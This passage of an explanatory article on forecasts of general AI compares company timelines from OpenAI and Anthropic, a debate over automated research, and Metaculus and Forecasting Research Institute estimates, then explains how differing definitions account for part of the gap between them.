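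The companies expect progress to continue. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend in time horizons continues, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Both companies sell these systems and need investors, so their dates deserve some skepticism, but not dismissal, because the companies also see unreleased models that outsiders don't.

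Automated research would matter even if LeCun is right. The claim that new methods take a long time to discover is based on how fast people discover them. If language models became good researchers without being generally intelligent, they might find the missing method sooner than people would. Sceptics reply that research depends on judgement and on slow, expensive experiments as much as on the number of researchers. For now, the rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues give some support to this view.

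Forecasters are spread about as widely as the researchers. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts that spring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the experts' median as 2050, and 2047 for forecasters with strong records. Both dates assume that general AI arrives this century, which the panel's median respondent thought 80% likely. The institute has said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

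Two groups looking at the same systems in the same year disagree by more than a decade about how far away general AI is, and different definitions explain some of the gap. The institute's panel had to imagine a machine that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a very high standard. But the Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which the institute's definition does not.
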